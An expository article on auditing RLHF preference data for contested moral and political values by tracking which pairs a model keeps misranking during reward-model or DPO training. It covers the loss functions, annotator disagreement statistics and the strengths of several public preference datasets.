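# Training dynamics as a way to find contested values in preference data

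## How preference data are made and what an audit looks for

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these judgments and train on them late in a model's development to steer it towards answers that people approve of. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some current methods don't use reinforcement learning and some of the feedback now comes from other models.

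Many of these comparisons are about accuracy or clear writing, but some involve contested values. Two responses about abortion, border policy or eating animals can differ mainly in their moral or political commitments, and people with different commitments will choose differently. A developer who trains on those choices takes a side, often without knowing which pairs involved a contested value. One way to look for such pairs afterward is to use training dynamics, the record of how a model treats each example over the course of training. Pairs that the model keeps ranking against their label, or whose ranking keeps changing, may be the ones on which people disagree. Judging this idea requires knowing how labels are made and how training uses them.

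### From a vote to a label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) describe this as the minimum that all preference datasets share. The datasets differ in subject, size and whether people or models wrote the responses.

In an invented example, a developer asks five annotators, people whose job is to compare responses, to choose between two responses to the prompt "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Response A answers that eating meat is a personal choice, and morally acceptable if the animals lived well. Response B answers that killing animals for food is wrong for anyone who has other things to eat. Both are polite and fluent, and they are about the same length. Three annotators prefer A and two prefer B.

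Annotators record their preferences in different formats. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. He says almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those who labeled the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Developers can also replace the annotators with an AI judge, a language model that picks the better response. A single call to one judge gives only one label, so there are no votes to compare.

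When annotators vote, the majority usually decides. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses α for the share of annotators who prefer one response to the other, and defines the aggregated datapoint as the prompt, the response that the majority preferred, and the other response. In the invented pair, three of the five annotators preferred A, so α is 0.6 and the stored row holds the prompt, A as chosen and B as rejected. If all five had preferred A, α would have been 1, but the stored row would have been the same.

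*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the method's assumptions that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. This is reasonable when the disagreement comes from slips of attention. If each annotator independently picks the better response three times in four, a majority of five picks it about nine times in ten. On the meat question, though, no response is better in that sense, and the vote mostly reflects who was on the panel. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) illustrates how much the panel can matter, using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of responses. On 9.2 per cent of the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners.

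### From a label to a loss

Training needs a rule that connects labels to numbers a model can produce. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of somebody preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

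The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. A reward model is a network that learns to produce such scores. For one pair its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the chosen response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser). The difference inside the brackets is the margin. When it is negative, the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, as measured by the label.

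A developer who still has the individual votes can use them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train on a soft label, the share α of annotators who preferred the first response. Put into the Bradley-Terry loss, with m for the margin of A over B, it gives

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\alpha \log \sigma(m) - (1-\alpha)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

For the meat pair the two losses part ways quickly:

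| Margin of A over B | Probability the model gives to A | Loss with the majority label "A" | Loss with the soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, exactly as it would if the vote were unanimous. Nothing in the training signal for this pair keeps the model's probability at 60 per cent. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, where the model's probability equals the vote share. Even then, as Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A pair that leaves everyone nearly indifferent ends up with the same small margin as a pair that divides people into two convinced camps. Like a majority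 label, a single annotator's label doesn't show whether other people disagree, and Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one person's choice with a preference that everyone shares.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. The method starts from the older goal: make the reward high, but charge the model for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this stage. The best possible model under that goal has a known form,

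$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model, given prompt x, writes response y; π_ref is the same probability under the reference model; β sets the price of moving away; and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

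Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one response from the score of another. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here g_w is the gain of the chosen response, meaning how far its log probability has risen above the reference model's, and g_l is the same quantity for the rejected response. The language model now supplies its own scores, in the form of these gains. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response A a log probability of −50 and the rejected response B one of −48, and after some training the model gives both −49. A's gain is 1 and B's is −1, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2, and the probability on the label is 0.55.

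DPO training normally begins with the model identical to the reference model, so every pair starts at a margin of exactly zero. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each correction, gives a pair more weight when the model ranks it wrongly. The weight is 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at a margin of +2. If a pair's margin stays negative even though its label has more weight than those of well-ranked pairs, something else in the data or in the starting model must be keeping it negative.

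### Epochs, checkpoints and what an auditor can write down

At each training step, the software computes the loss on a batch of pairs and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. An epoch is one full pass through the training pairs, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at a particular step. Anyone with a checkpoint can run every pair through it and record the two scores, the margin, the probability on the label, the loss, and whether the model scored the response labelled as preferred higher than the other.

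Ten checkpoints give ten such entries per pair. In an invented run, a pair in which the rejected response gets a sum wrong might show margins of 0.4, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6 at four successive checkpoints, while the meat pair shows 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) popularized records of this kind for ordinary classification tasks. It reduces each example to two numbers, the average probability on its label over the epochs and the spread of that probability, both from a single training run.

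The record is harder to keep in preference training because the standard tools mostly report averages and runs are short. The DPO metrics in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, are means over many pairs, so an auditor has to add code that stores the values for each pair. The manual's sample command trains for one epoch, so a record with one entry per epoch would have only one entry. Runs are short partly because of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and gets worse on new ones. The InstructGPT developers found that a single pass over shuffled comparisons was enough to overfit their reward model, because comparisons from the same prompt are so similar. They avoided this by putting all comparisons from a prompt into the same batch.

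An auditor can respond by saving checkpoints within the epoch, since Swayamdipta and colleagues note that their statistics can be computed by step as well as by epoch. The other option is to keep some pairs out of training and score them after every epoch, which *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes for the same kind of record. The choice matters because a large model that sees the meat pair often enough will memorize its label, and the pair's margin will then look no different from any other. Keeping the pair out of training prevents the model from memorizing its label.

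### The audit argument

The auditor here is anyone, inside or outside the company, who has the pairs and can train a model on them but cannot go back and ask the annotators. This position is common. Chen and colleagues observed in 2024 that the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single annotator per pair or release only the aggregated label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed vote shares and had to discard most of one dataset because only a small part of it had more than one label per comparison. Some publishers add the individual labels later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2 first included only the mean scores of five annotators and has since added the individual scores.

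Collecting new votes is expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about 500,000 dollars, with much of the first batches thrown away, and adds that contracts often forbid releasing some of the data. Asking five people about each pair instead of one multiplies the annotation bill by roughly five. A method that detects disagreement from the training record would save most of that expense, because the developer runs the training anyway and an outsider can repeat it on a small model for far less. At the least, an auditor could use it to choose a few hundred pairs for people to review again.

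Call a pair contested if annotators would split on it because their values differ. The case for the audit is then:

1. Contested pairs are harder for a model to fit than other pairs.
2. Pairs that are hard to fit show up in the training record as misranked or unstable.
3. Few other things produce the same trace.
4. So the pairs that the record flags are probably contested.

Premise 1 has a plausible mechanism, although a single pair cannot show it. If a thousand pairs like the one about meat are each judged by a fresh panel of five, drawn from a population in which 60 per cent favor the permissive answer, that answer wins the vote on about 68 per cent of the pairs. A model that cannot tell from the text which pairs it wins does best by giving the permissive answer the same margin on every pair, about 0.8, and so it misranks the other 32 per cent. But the mechanism requires the panels to vary.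 If the same five people judge all thousand pairs and always split three to two along the same line, every label favors the same side. The model then fits the labels easily, and nothing in the labels or the fit shows that every vote was split.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, because fitting a pair means giving it a clearly positive margin. The main exception is memorization.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. An annotator who clicks the wrong button also produces a label that the model has trouble learning. So might an unclear prompt, two responses of nearly equal quality, a subject that appears only once in the data, or a starting model with a strong bias. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in ten is contested and that the audit flags 60 per cent of those. If it also flags 5 per cent of the ordinary pairs, 57 per cent of all flagged pairs are contested, which would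 make the audit useful. If it flags 30 per cent of the ordinary pairs, that figure drops to 18 per cent. Flagging 90 per cent of the contested pairs instead of 60 would then help little, because three out of four flags would still be false alarms.

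## Which disagreements are about values, and which datasets record them

Annotators disagree because they hold different values, like different styles, read the prompt differently or make mistakes, and a three-to-two vote looks the same whatever the cause. The audit's usefulness therefore depends partly on how often they disagree over values, and testing it requires data that records which disagreements those are.

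### Telling values from taste, ambiguity and error

A preference pair involves a contested value when people disagree about which response is better because they hold different moral, political or social commitments. They would still disagree if they all understood the prompt the same way and knew the same facts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects disagreements from two preference datasets, and its examples help separate value disagreements from other kinds of disagreement.

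One user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses are poems about beans. Annotators who choose different poems have different tastes, and they have little reason to think each other wrong.

Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. In one response the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of an underspecified instruction, and one more sentence from the user would have settled which was better.

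A third user asked for an efficient algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group. One response used Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. An annotator who can't check the mathematics may go by how convincing each response sounds, a mistake that someone who knows the subject could correct.

The prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" received two responses, one that rejected physical discipline altogether and one that started listing methods. More context or expert knowledge might narrow the annotators' disagreement, but won't end it if they differ about what people may do to animals.

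In practice, values are mixed with beliefs about facts. One annotator may reject the list of methods because hitting a dog is cruel, another because it makes dogs aggressive, and evidence could change the second annotator's mind. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) separates the two to build a dataset from an international values survey. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, it sorts the survey's 59 groups of questions into prescriptive beliefs about what people ought to do, descriptive beliefs such as whether elections are fair, and "primitive" beliefs, which cover personal practices such as how often someone attends religious services. It keeps only the 41 prescriptive groups. Contested values in preference data are disagreements over prescriptive beliefs, but an annotator's single click doesn't show which kind of belief was behind it.

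Uncontroversial prompts can also lead to disagreements about values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that draws on faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. A search for words like "abortion" or "immigration" would miss this pair of responses.

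One way to identify the cause of a disagreement is to look at many judgments by the same person. Someone who objects to harsh treatment of animals should object to it repeatedly, while a slip on one pair doesn't predict much about the next. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* applies this idea to safety labels. It models each annotator's labeling behavior with more than 80 per cent accuracy, then uses the model to distinguish differences in how annotators interpret the safety instructions from systematic differences in priorities between demographic groups. This only works if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person, and most preference datasets don't.

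### How often annotators split, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released the individual annotators' judgments with the help of the datasets' creators. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who chose a response or declared a tie and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

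They count a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs on which everybody recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverge. Strong disagreement, where at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative, is less common. In the held-out test sets, it occurs on 74 of 500 pairs (15 per cent) in MultiPref and 69 of 576 (12 per cent) in HelpSteer2.

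Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement, is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A version that penalizes large differences more heavily is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Both are low, but a low kappa can result from disagreements about formatting, such as the use of bullet points, as well as from moral ones.

The researchers read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into four classes. Three of them then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a pair. These trained readers had the full text but agreed only moderately about why annotators had disagreed. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when a match required exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure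 that here gave credit for partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62.

| Cause | Class | Share of diverging pairs, MultiPref | Share of diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Style | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Style | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Style | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals | 4% | 4% |
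| One response complies, the other refuses | Refusals | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | Refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and invented facts | Errors | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format and underspecified prompts are also common causes. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to individual preferences and less to annotator error. But an individual preference in their sense need not be a value. It can be a preference for 53 words about gold and silver necklaces instead of 356.

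The taxonomy has no row for moral or political commitments. The refusal class comes closest, because a decision about whether to help someone plan a video game about overthrowing the US government, one of the examples, usually involves a judgment about what is harmful or permissible. Adding up its four rows gives 45 per cent of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 8 per cent in HelpSteer2. Multiplying by the share of pairs that diverge gives an upper estimate for each whole dataset:

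$$0.45 \times 0.39 \approx 0.18 \quad \text{(MultiPref)}, \qquad 0.08 \times 0.24 \approx 0.02 \quad \text{(HelpSteer2)}$$

At most about 18 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref, and 2 per cent in HelpSteer2, diverge over safety or refusals. The true shares are probably lower, because adding the rows counts a pair twice if it falls under both "safety" and "both refuse". The MultiPref column adds up to 161 per cent and the HelpSteer2 column to 162, so the average diverging pair has about 1.6 causes. If the rows overlapped completely, only the largest would count, and the shares would drop to 8 per cent and 1 per cent. The capabilities row hardly belongs in a count of value disagreements, since its example is a garbled arithmetic problem that one response declined to solve.

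These numbers are rough. Even if they rest on 100 coded pairs from each dataset, sampling error alone could move the 45 per cent by about ten points either way, and the 8 per cent could be as high as 15. The estimate also covers only safety and refusals, so it would miss two responses that both answer a question about taxation, one leaning left and the other right. And it may include pairs that don't differ over values, such as two refusals that differ only in politeness.

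The ninefold gap between the datasets probably has much to do with their prompts. Part of MultiPref comes from prompts that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness, which models tend to refuse. The rate of value disagreement in preference data depends on the mix of prompts, so a developer with a different mix should expect a different rate.

A pair of responses can reveal a clash of values only if the two express different values, and usually they come from models that lean the same way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had prepared three of the four to represent the two poles of a value dimension and a balanced position. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious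 values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People in every country were spread widely across both dimensions, but nearly all the English responses from the 21 language models the researchers tested fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a region that matched 41 per cent of the human preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent of the time. Most annotators who wanted a religious answer to the grieving user would never have seen one, and the data would not record their disagreement with the others. An audit can't recover that disagreement, because every signal from training depends on the responses in the dataset.

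The proportion of an audit's flags that are correct depends heavily on the share of contested pairs in the dataset, even when the method stays the same. For the audit that flags 60 per cent of contested pairs and 5 per cent of the rest, 57 per cent of flags are correct when one pair in ten is contested. That rises to 72 per cent if 18 per cent of pairs are contested, the upper estimate for MultiPref, and falls to 20 per cent if 2 per cent are, as in HelpSteer2.

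### Datasets that keep individual judgments

A good test set for the audit would have several independent judgments of each pair, some evidence of why people disagreed, and enough ordinary pairs to count false alarms. Each available dataset has only some of these.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are most useful for ordinary pairs. Most of their prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and annotators agreed on a large share of the pairs, so auditors can use them to test whether misranked or wavering pairs are the ones that divide people. It is harder to tell whether people are divided over values, because only Zhang, Wang and colleagues have labeled the causes of disagreement, and only in small samples. HelpSteer2 has so few disagreements over safety that a successful audit of it would mostly find disagreements over length and layout. Auditors would also need a version other than its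 original release of about 10,000 pairs, which left out those with high disagreement.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is larger than its predecessor, HelpSteer2. NVIDIA lists 40,476 preference samples, with individual judgments from up to three annotators and a short reason for each judgment. The reasons can help an auditor see why annotators disagreed, which vote counts don't show. For example, one annotator may object to a response's length and another to its moral tone.

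PRISM focuses much more on values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked participants to hold some conversations about anything they liked, some about something that represented their values, and some about a subject on which people in their community would disagree. The last two types make up 61 per cent of the conversations and cover topics including abortion, immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Participants rated responses on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. Each score links to the participant's pseudonymous identity and detailed profile.

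But each participant judged only their own conversations. As Jha points out, no two people in PRISM rated the same item, so the dataset has no vote splits for an audit to predict. An auditor can still check whether flagged pairs come disproportionately from the controversy-guided conversations. That would be weak evidence, since Kirk and colleagues warn that a conversation's type doesn't perfectly match how subjective it is.

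Zhang, Milli and colleagues give another reason for caution. They had an AI judge relabel PRISM's original responses according to which one better expressed a given value, such as traditional values, and then trained models on those labels. The trained models' win rates against the untrained model were close to chance. Most of the response pairs differed too little on these values for a model to learn from them, even though PRISM was collected with controversy in mind. PRISM may be more useful for checking whether a participant was nearly indifferent between two responses. If a model gets a pair wrong that the participant scored 71 and 70, that near-indifference is enough to explain the error, without any appeal to values.

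Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset in response. They asked a model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values, rather than sampling each one independently, and added one default response. In their tests, this raised the chance that a set of four contains a traditional response from 15 to 60 per cent, and a survival response from 30 to 53 per cent. Models trained on PRISM's prompts with responses produced this way won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons against the untrained model on the targeted value.

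The full dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and 44 per cent of the comparisons come with a written explanation. This makes Community Alignment probably the best public dataset for checking whether flags coincide with disagreement over values. One drawback is that annotators picked only their favorite of four responses, so we don't know whether someone who chose C prefers A or B. If ten annotators' choices are spread evenly over the four responses, only five annotators, on average, show a preference between any given two.

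Converting choices into pairs also affects what a model sees. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, turned the balanced English part of Community Alignment into about 137,000 preference pairs, three for each choice, and PRISM into about 57,900. Pairs from the same choice share a winner, so an auditor who counted them as independent observations would overstate the evidence.

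CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, records how people rank responses and why (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. They then rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The prompts are synthetic and deliberately contested. One asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and another asks how a manager could legally avoid hiring women. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 participants each. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, so the dataset has almost 6,000 pairs, each with a fairly good measure of how participants split between the two responses.

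The criteria show that even on these subjects, disagreements are only partly about values. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, another calls for the relevant Islamic context, and a third calls for simple analogies. Two people who rank the responses differently may disagree about religion or about teaching style, and an auditor can check their ratings to see which. CoVal lacks ordinary pairs for comparison, so an audit that flags most of the dataset may have found contested values or may simply flag most pairs of any kind.

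The data come from an earlier study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). Its participants ranked responses, and about 80 per cent of the time they agreed with a model that ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants can disagree with the Model Spec while agreeing with one another, so studying disagreement among them requires their individual judgments. The dataset, described in OpenAI's card *Public input on model behavior*, includes a file on the annotators and two on the conversations.

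DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, has by far the largest panels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, showed annotators a chatbot conversation and asked them to judge the safety of its last response. In DICES-350, one part of the dataset, 104 annotators rated each of 350 conversations, giving 36,400 rows. These figures exclude 19 unreliable annotators. Safety experts rated the same conversations and explained their ratings. With 104 votes, the standard error on a 60 per cent share is about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for ten votes and 24 for four. However, DICES has one response per conversation and no preference pairs, so it can't be used for DPO as it stands. Researchers can still use it to test whether a safety classifier's training record tracks disagreement.

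Agarwal and colleagues built the preference pairs in PLURAL from survey answers instead of human judgments of responses. They gave a language model a survey respondent's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions, and had it write realistic prompts, each with one response that fits the answers and one that opposes them. Repeating this for 2,000 respondents in 20 countries produced about 500,000 pairs. To check that the responses still reflected the respondents' values, they trained a classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 78.0 per cent of the time using the generated responses and 89.4 per cent using the original survey answers, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

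Since the model wrote separate pairs for each respondent, PLURAL has no vote splits either. Its advantage is that the source of every label is known. An auditor could take respondents who gave opposite answers to one survey question, mix their pairs with a large set of uncontroversial ones, and try to find the conflict from the training record. If the audit failed even with hundreds of similar pairs deliberately labeled in opposite directions, it would be unlikely to work on real data. Success would be weaker evidence, because the value difference is clearer in synthetic pairs than in most pairs human annotators see.

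| Dataset | Who judged | People per item | What is kept about them | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 189 people recruited on Prolific | 4: two crowdworkers and two experts | Crowdworker or expert | Choice on a five-point scale |
| HelpSteer2, individual scores | About 1,000 US crowdworkers | 3 to 5 | No identities | Score of 1 to 5 for each response |
| HelpSteer3 | NVIDIA's annotators | Up to 3 | A short reason for each judgment | Preference score |
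| PRISM | 1,396 people from around the world | 1 | Pseudonymous identity, demographics, stated values | Score of 1 to 100 for each response |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Identity and demographics; explanations for 44% of comparisons | Choice of one response in four |
| CoVal | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 17 | Annotator file; ratings of criteria | Ranking of four responses |
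| DICES-350 | Crowd annotators, plus safety experts | 104, without the experts | Identity and demographics | Safety ratings of one response |
| PLURAL | Nobody; a model wrote the pairs from 2,000 people's survey answers | 1 survey respondent | Country, sex, age, education | Derived from survey answers |

The datasets richest in contested values are also the least typical, because their makers chose the prompts to bring out disagreement. In Community Alignment and CoVal, they chose the responses for this purpose too. These datasets are suitable for measuring how many contested pairs an audit catches, but a larger share of the audit's flags will be correct on them than on a developer's ordinary data, for the same reason that the share was larger on MultiPref than on HelpSteer2.

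### What a handful of votes can establish

Even direct votes are an imperfect record of which pairs are contested. If 80 per cent of people would choose response A, a panel of three is unanimous 52 per cent of the time, a panel of four 41 per cent and a panel of ten 11 per cent. An auditor who treats every unanimous pair in MultiPref as uncontested will therefore count some correct flags as false alarms. Dissent can also come from annotator error. If each annotator makes a mistake on one pair in ten, about a third of the pairs with a clearly better response will draw at least one dissenting vote from a panel of four.

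*Whose Gold?* compares crowdworkers with experts and shows how hard small panels are to interpret. MultiPref's creators assumed that annotators within each group don't vary, but Jha found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, counting a tie as a separate answer. Any "expert majority" on those pairs depends on a rule for breaking the deadlock. Across several such rules, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5 to 29.8 per cent of pairs.

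Jha's figure of 9.2 per cent for opposite winners does not depend on the choice of rule, because it covers only the pairs on which each group agreed internally, 27.6 per cent of the dataset. The groups gave different labels on 23.6 per cent of these pairs, mostly because one group chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Results were similar on a second dataset, MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts differed on 30.5 per cent of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5 per cent.

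Jha calls the 9.2 per cent a floor, since such pairs are probably the easier ones. The same 265 or so reversals are 2.5 per cent of all 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, though, and that figure is the bottom of the range.

A reversal also need not mean that crowdworkers and experts want different things. Reversals would also occur in a single population where each annotator independently picks the less popular response 18 per cent of the time, with no ties. If two annotators from that population were labelled crowdworkers and two others experts, the pairs would choose opposite winners in about 9 per cent of the cases where each pair agreed internally, close to the 9.2 per cent that Jha observed.

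Other results in *Whose Gold?* make some difference likely. Three AI judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which wouldn't happen if the group labels were arbitrary. The gap is modest, and it disappears in the averages that developers usually look at. Both groups ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Jha calculates that changing the annotators would alter a ten-model ranking with a probability of 0.86, because the models would be closer together. In any case, a reward model trains on the individual labels, not on the ranking.

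MultiPref's public labels allow a more direct test. One can regroup the four annotators on each pair so that each group has one crowdworker and one expert, then count the reversals again. If the mixed groups reverse each other as often as the original groups do, individual variation explains the result, while fewer reversals would mean that crowdworkers and experts differ as groups.

Even then, the difference might have little to do with values. MultiPref groups people by expertise, partly based on education, and an expert may notice an error that a crowdworker misses. To find contested values, it would be better to group annotators by religion, politics or country. PRISM records religion but has no shared items. Community Alignment has shared prompts, so it allows comparisons between demographic groups, but the way annotators were recruited can affect the results. Verhoeven and colleagues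 found that the dataset's least-educated annotators came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment, so an apparent disagreement between education groups could be a difference between the two waves.

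## Pairs that a model keeps ranking the wrong way round

An auditor who has no votes can begin with the pairs that a trained model still ranks against their label. The number of such pairs depends on how they are measured, because researchers use the word "misranked" for several measurements that often give different results for the same pair. One of these measurements would flag more than half the pairs in a widely used dataset.

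### What "misranked" can mean

A reward model misranks a pair when its margin is negative. DPO has no separate reward model, so an auditor has to choose between two substitutes for that margin. The first is the DPO margin, β(g_w − g_l), which is negative when the chosen response has gained less log probability than the rejected one since training began. The second ignores the starting point and compares how likely the tuned model is to write each response. Chen and colleagues use "reward accuracy" for the share of pairs with a positive DPO margin, and "ranking accuracy" for the share where the tuned model is more likely to write the chosen response.

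Suppose that for the pair about eating meat, the reference model gives the chosen response A a log probability of −60 and the rejected response B one of −50. Training changes these to −57 and −51. A has gained 3 and B has lost 1, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.4, and by that measure the model ranks the pair correctly. But B's log probability is still 6 higher, so the model is about 400 times more likely to write B than A. Conversely, if A starts 7 ahead and training cuts its lead to 4, A is still more probable, but the margin is −0.3.

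Raw probabilities also depend heavily on length. A response's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments). Every token makes the sum more negative, so longer responses tend to be less probable, and the chosen response is usually the longer one. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to Zephyr 7B, on test pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic. Ranking accuracy was between 45.5 and 46.7 per cent, and models that had gone through preference training did no better than the rest. Dividing the log probabilities by length raised accuracy to between 49.5 and 52.9 per cent, still about chance. An auditor who used raw probabilities would flag more than half the pairs, so the margin is the better guide.

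Whether the model trained on the pair also matters. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) trained 250 image classifiers on random selections of nine tenths of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, so that each image was in the training set for some networks and held out for others. The networks classified some held-out images quickly and consistently, but their answer nearly always contradicted the label. These included mislabeled images and birds photographed against a blue sky, which look like airplanes. The networks disagreed with each other about other held-out images, often because the photograph was unclear or showed a rare kind of bird.

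Preference pairs may divide in a similar way, though Baldock and colleagues tested only image classifiers. If every model trained without a pair misranks it, the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data. If only some models do, the rest of the data don't clearly favor either response, and the pair is more like those whose ranking changes from epoch to epoch.

Baldock and colleagues also gave 40 per cent of the training images random labels. The networks first treated these images as members of their original class and learned the false labels only later. The number of misranked training pairs therefore depends on when during training an auditor counts them. A pair is persistently misranked if its margin stays negative through most or all of training, or whenever the pair is held out. The held-out test is more dependable because it rules out memorization.

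### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues tested whether DPO corrects the rankings of the model it starts from. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop training, the models had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs they initially misranked by raw probability. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

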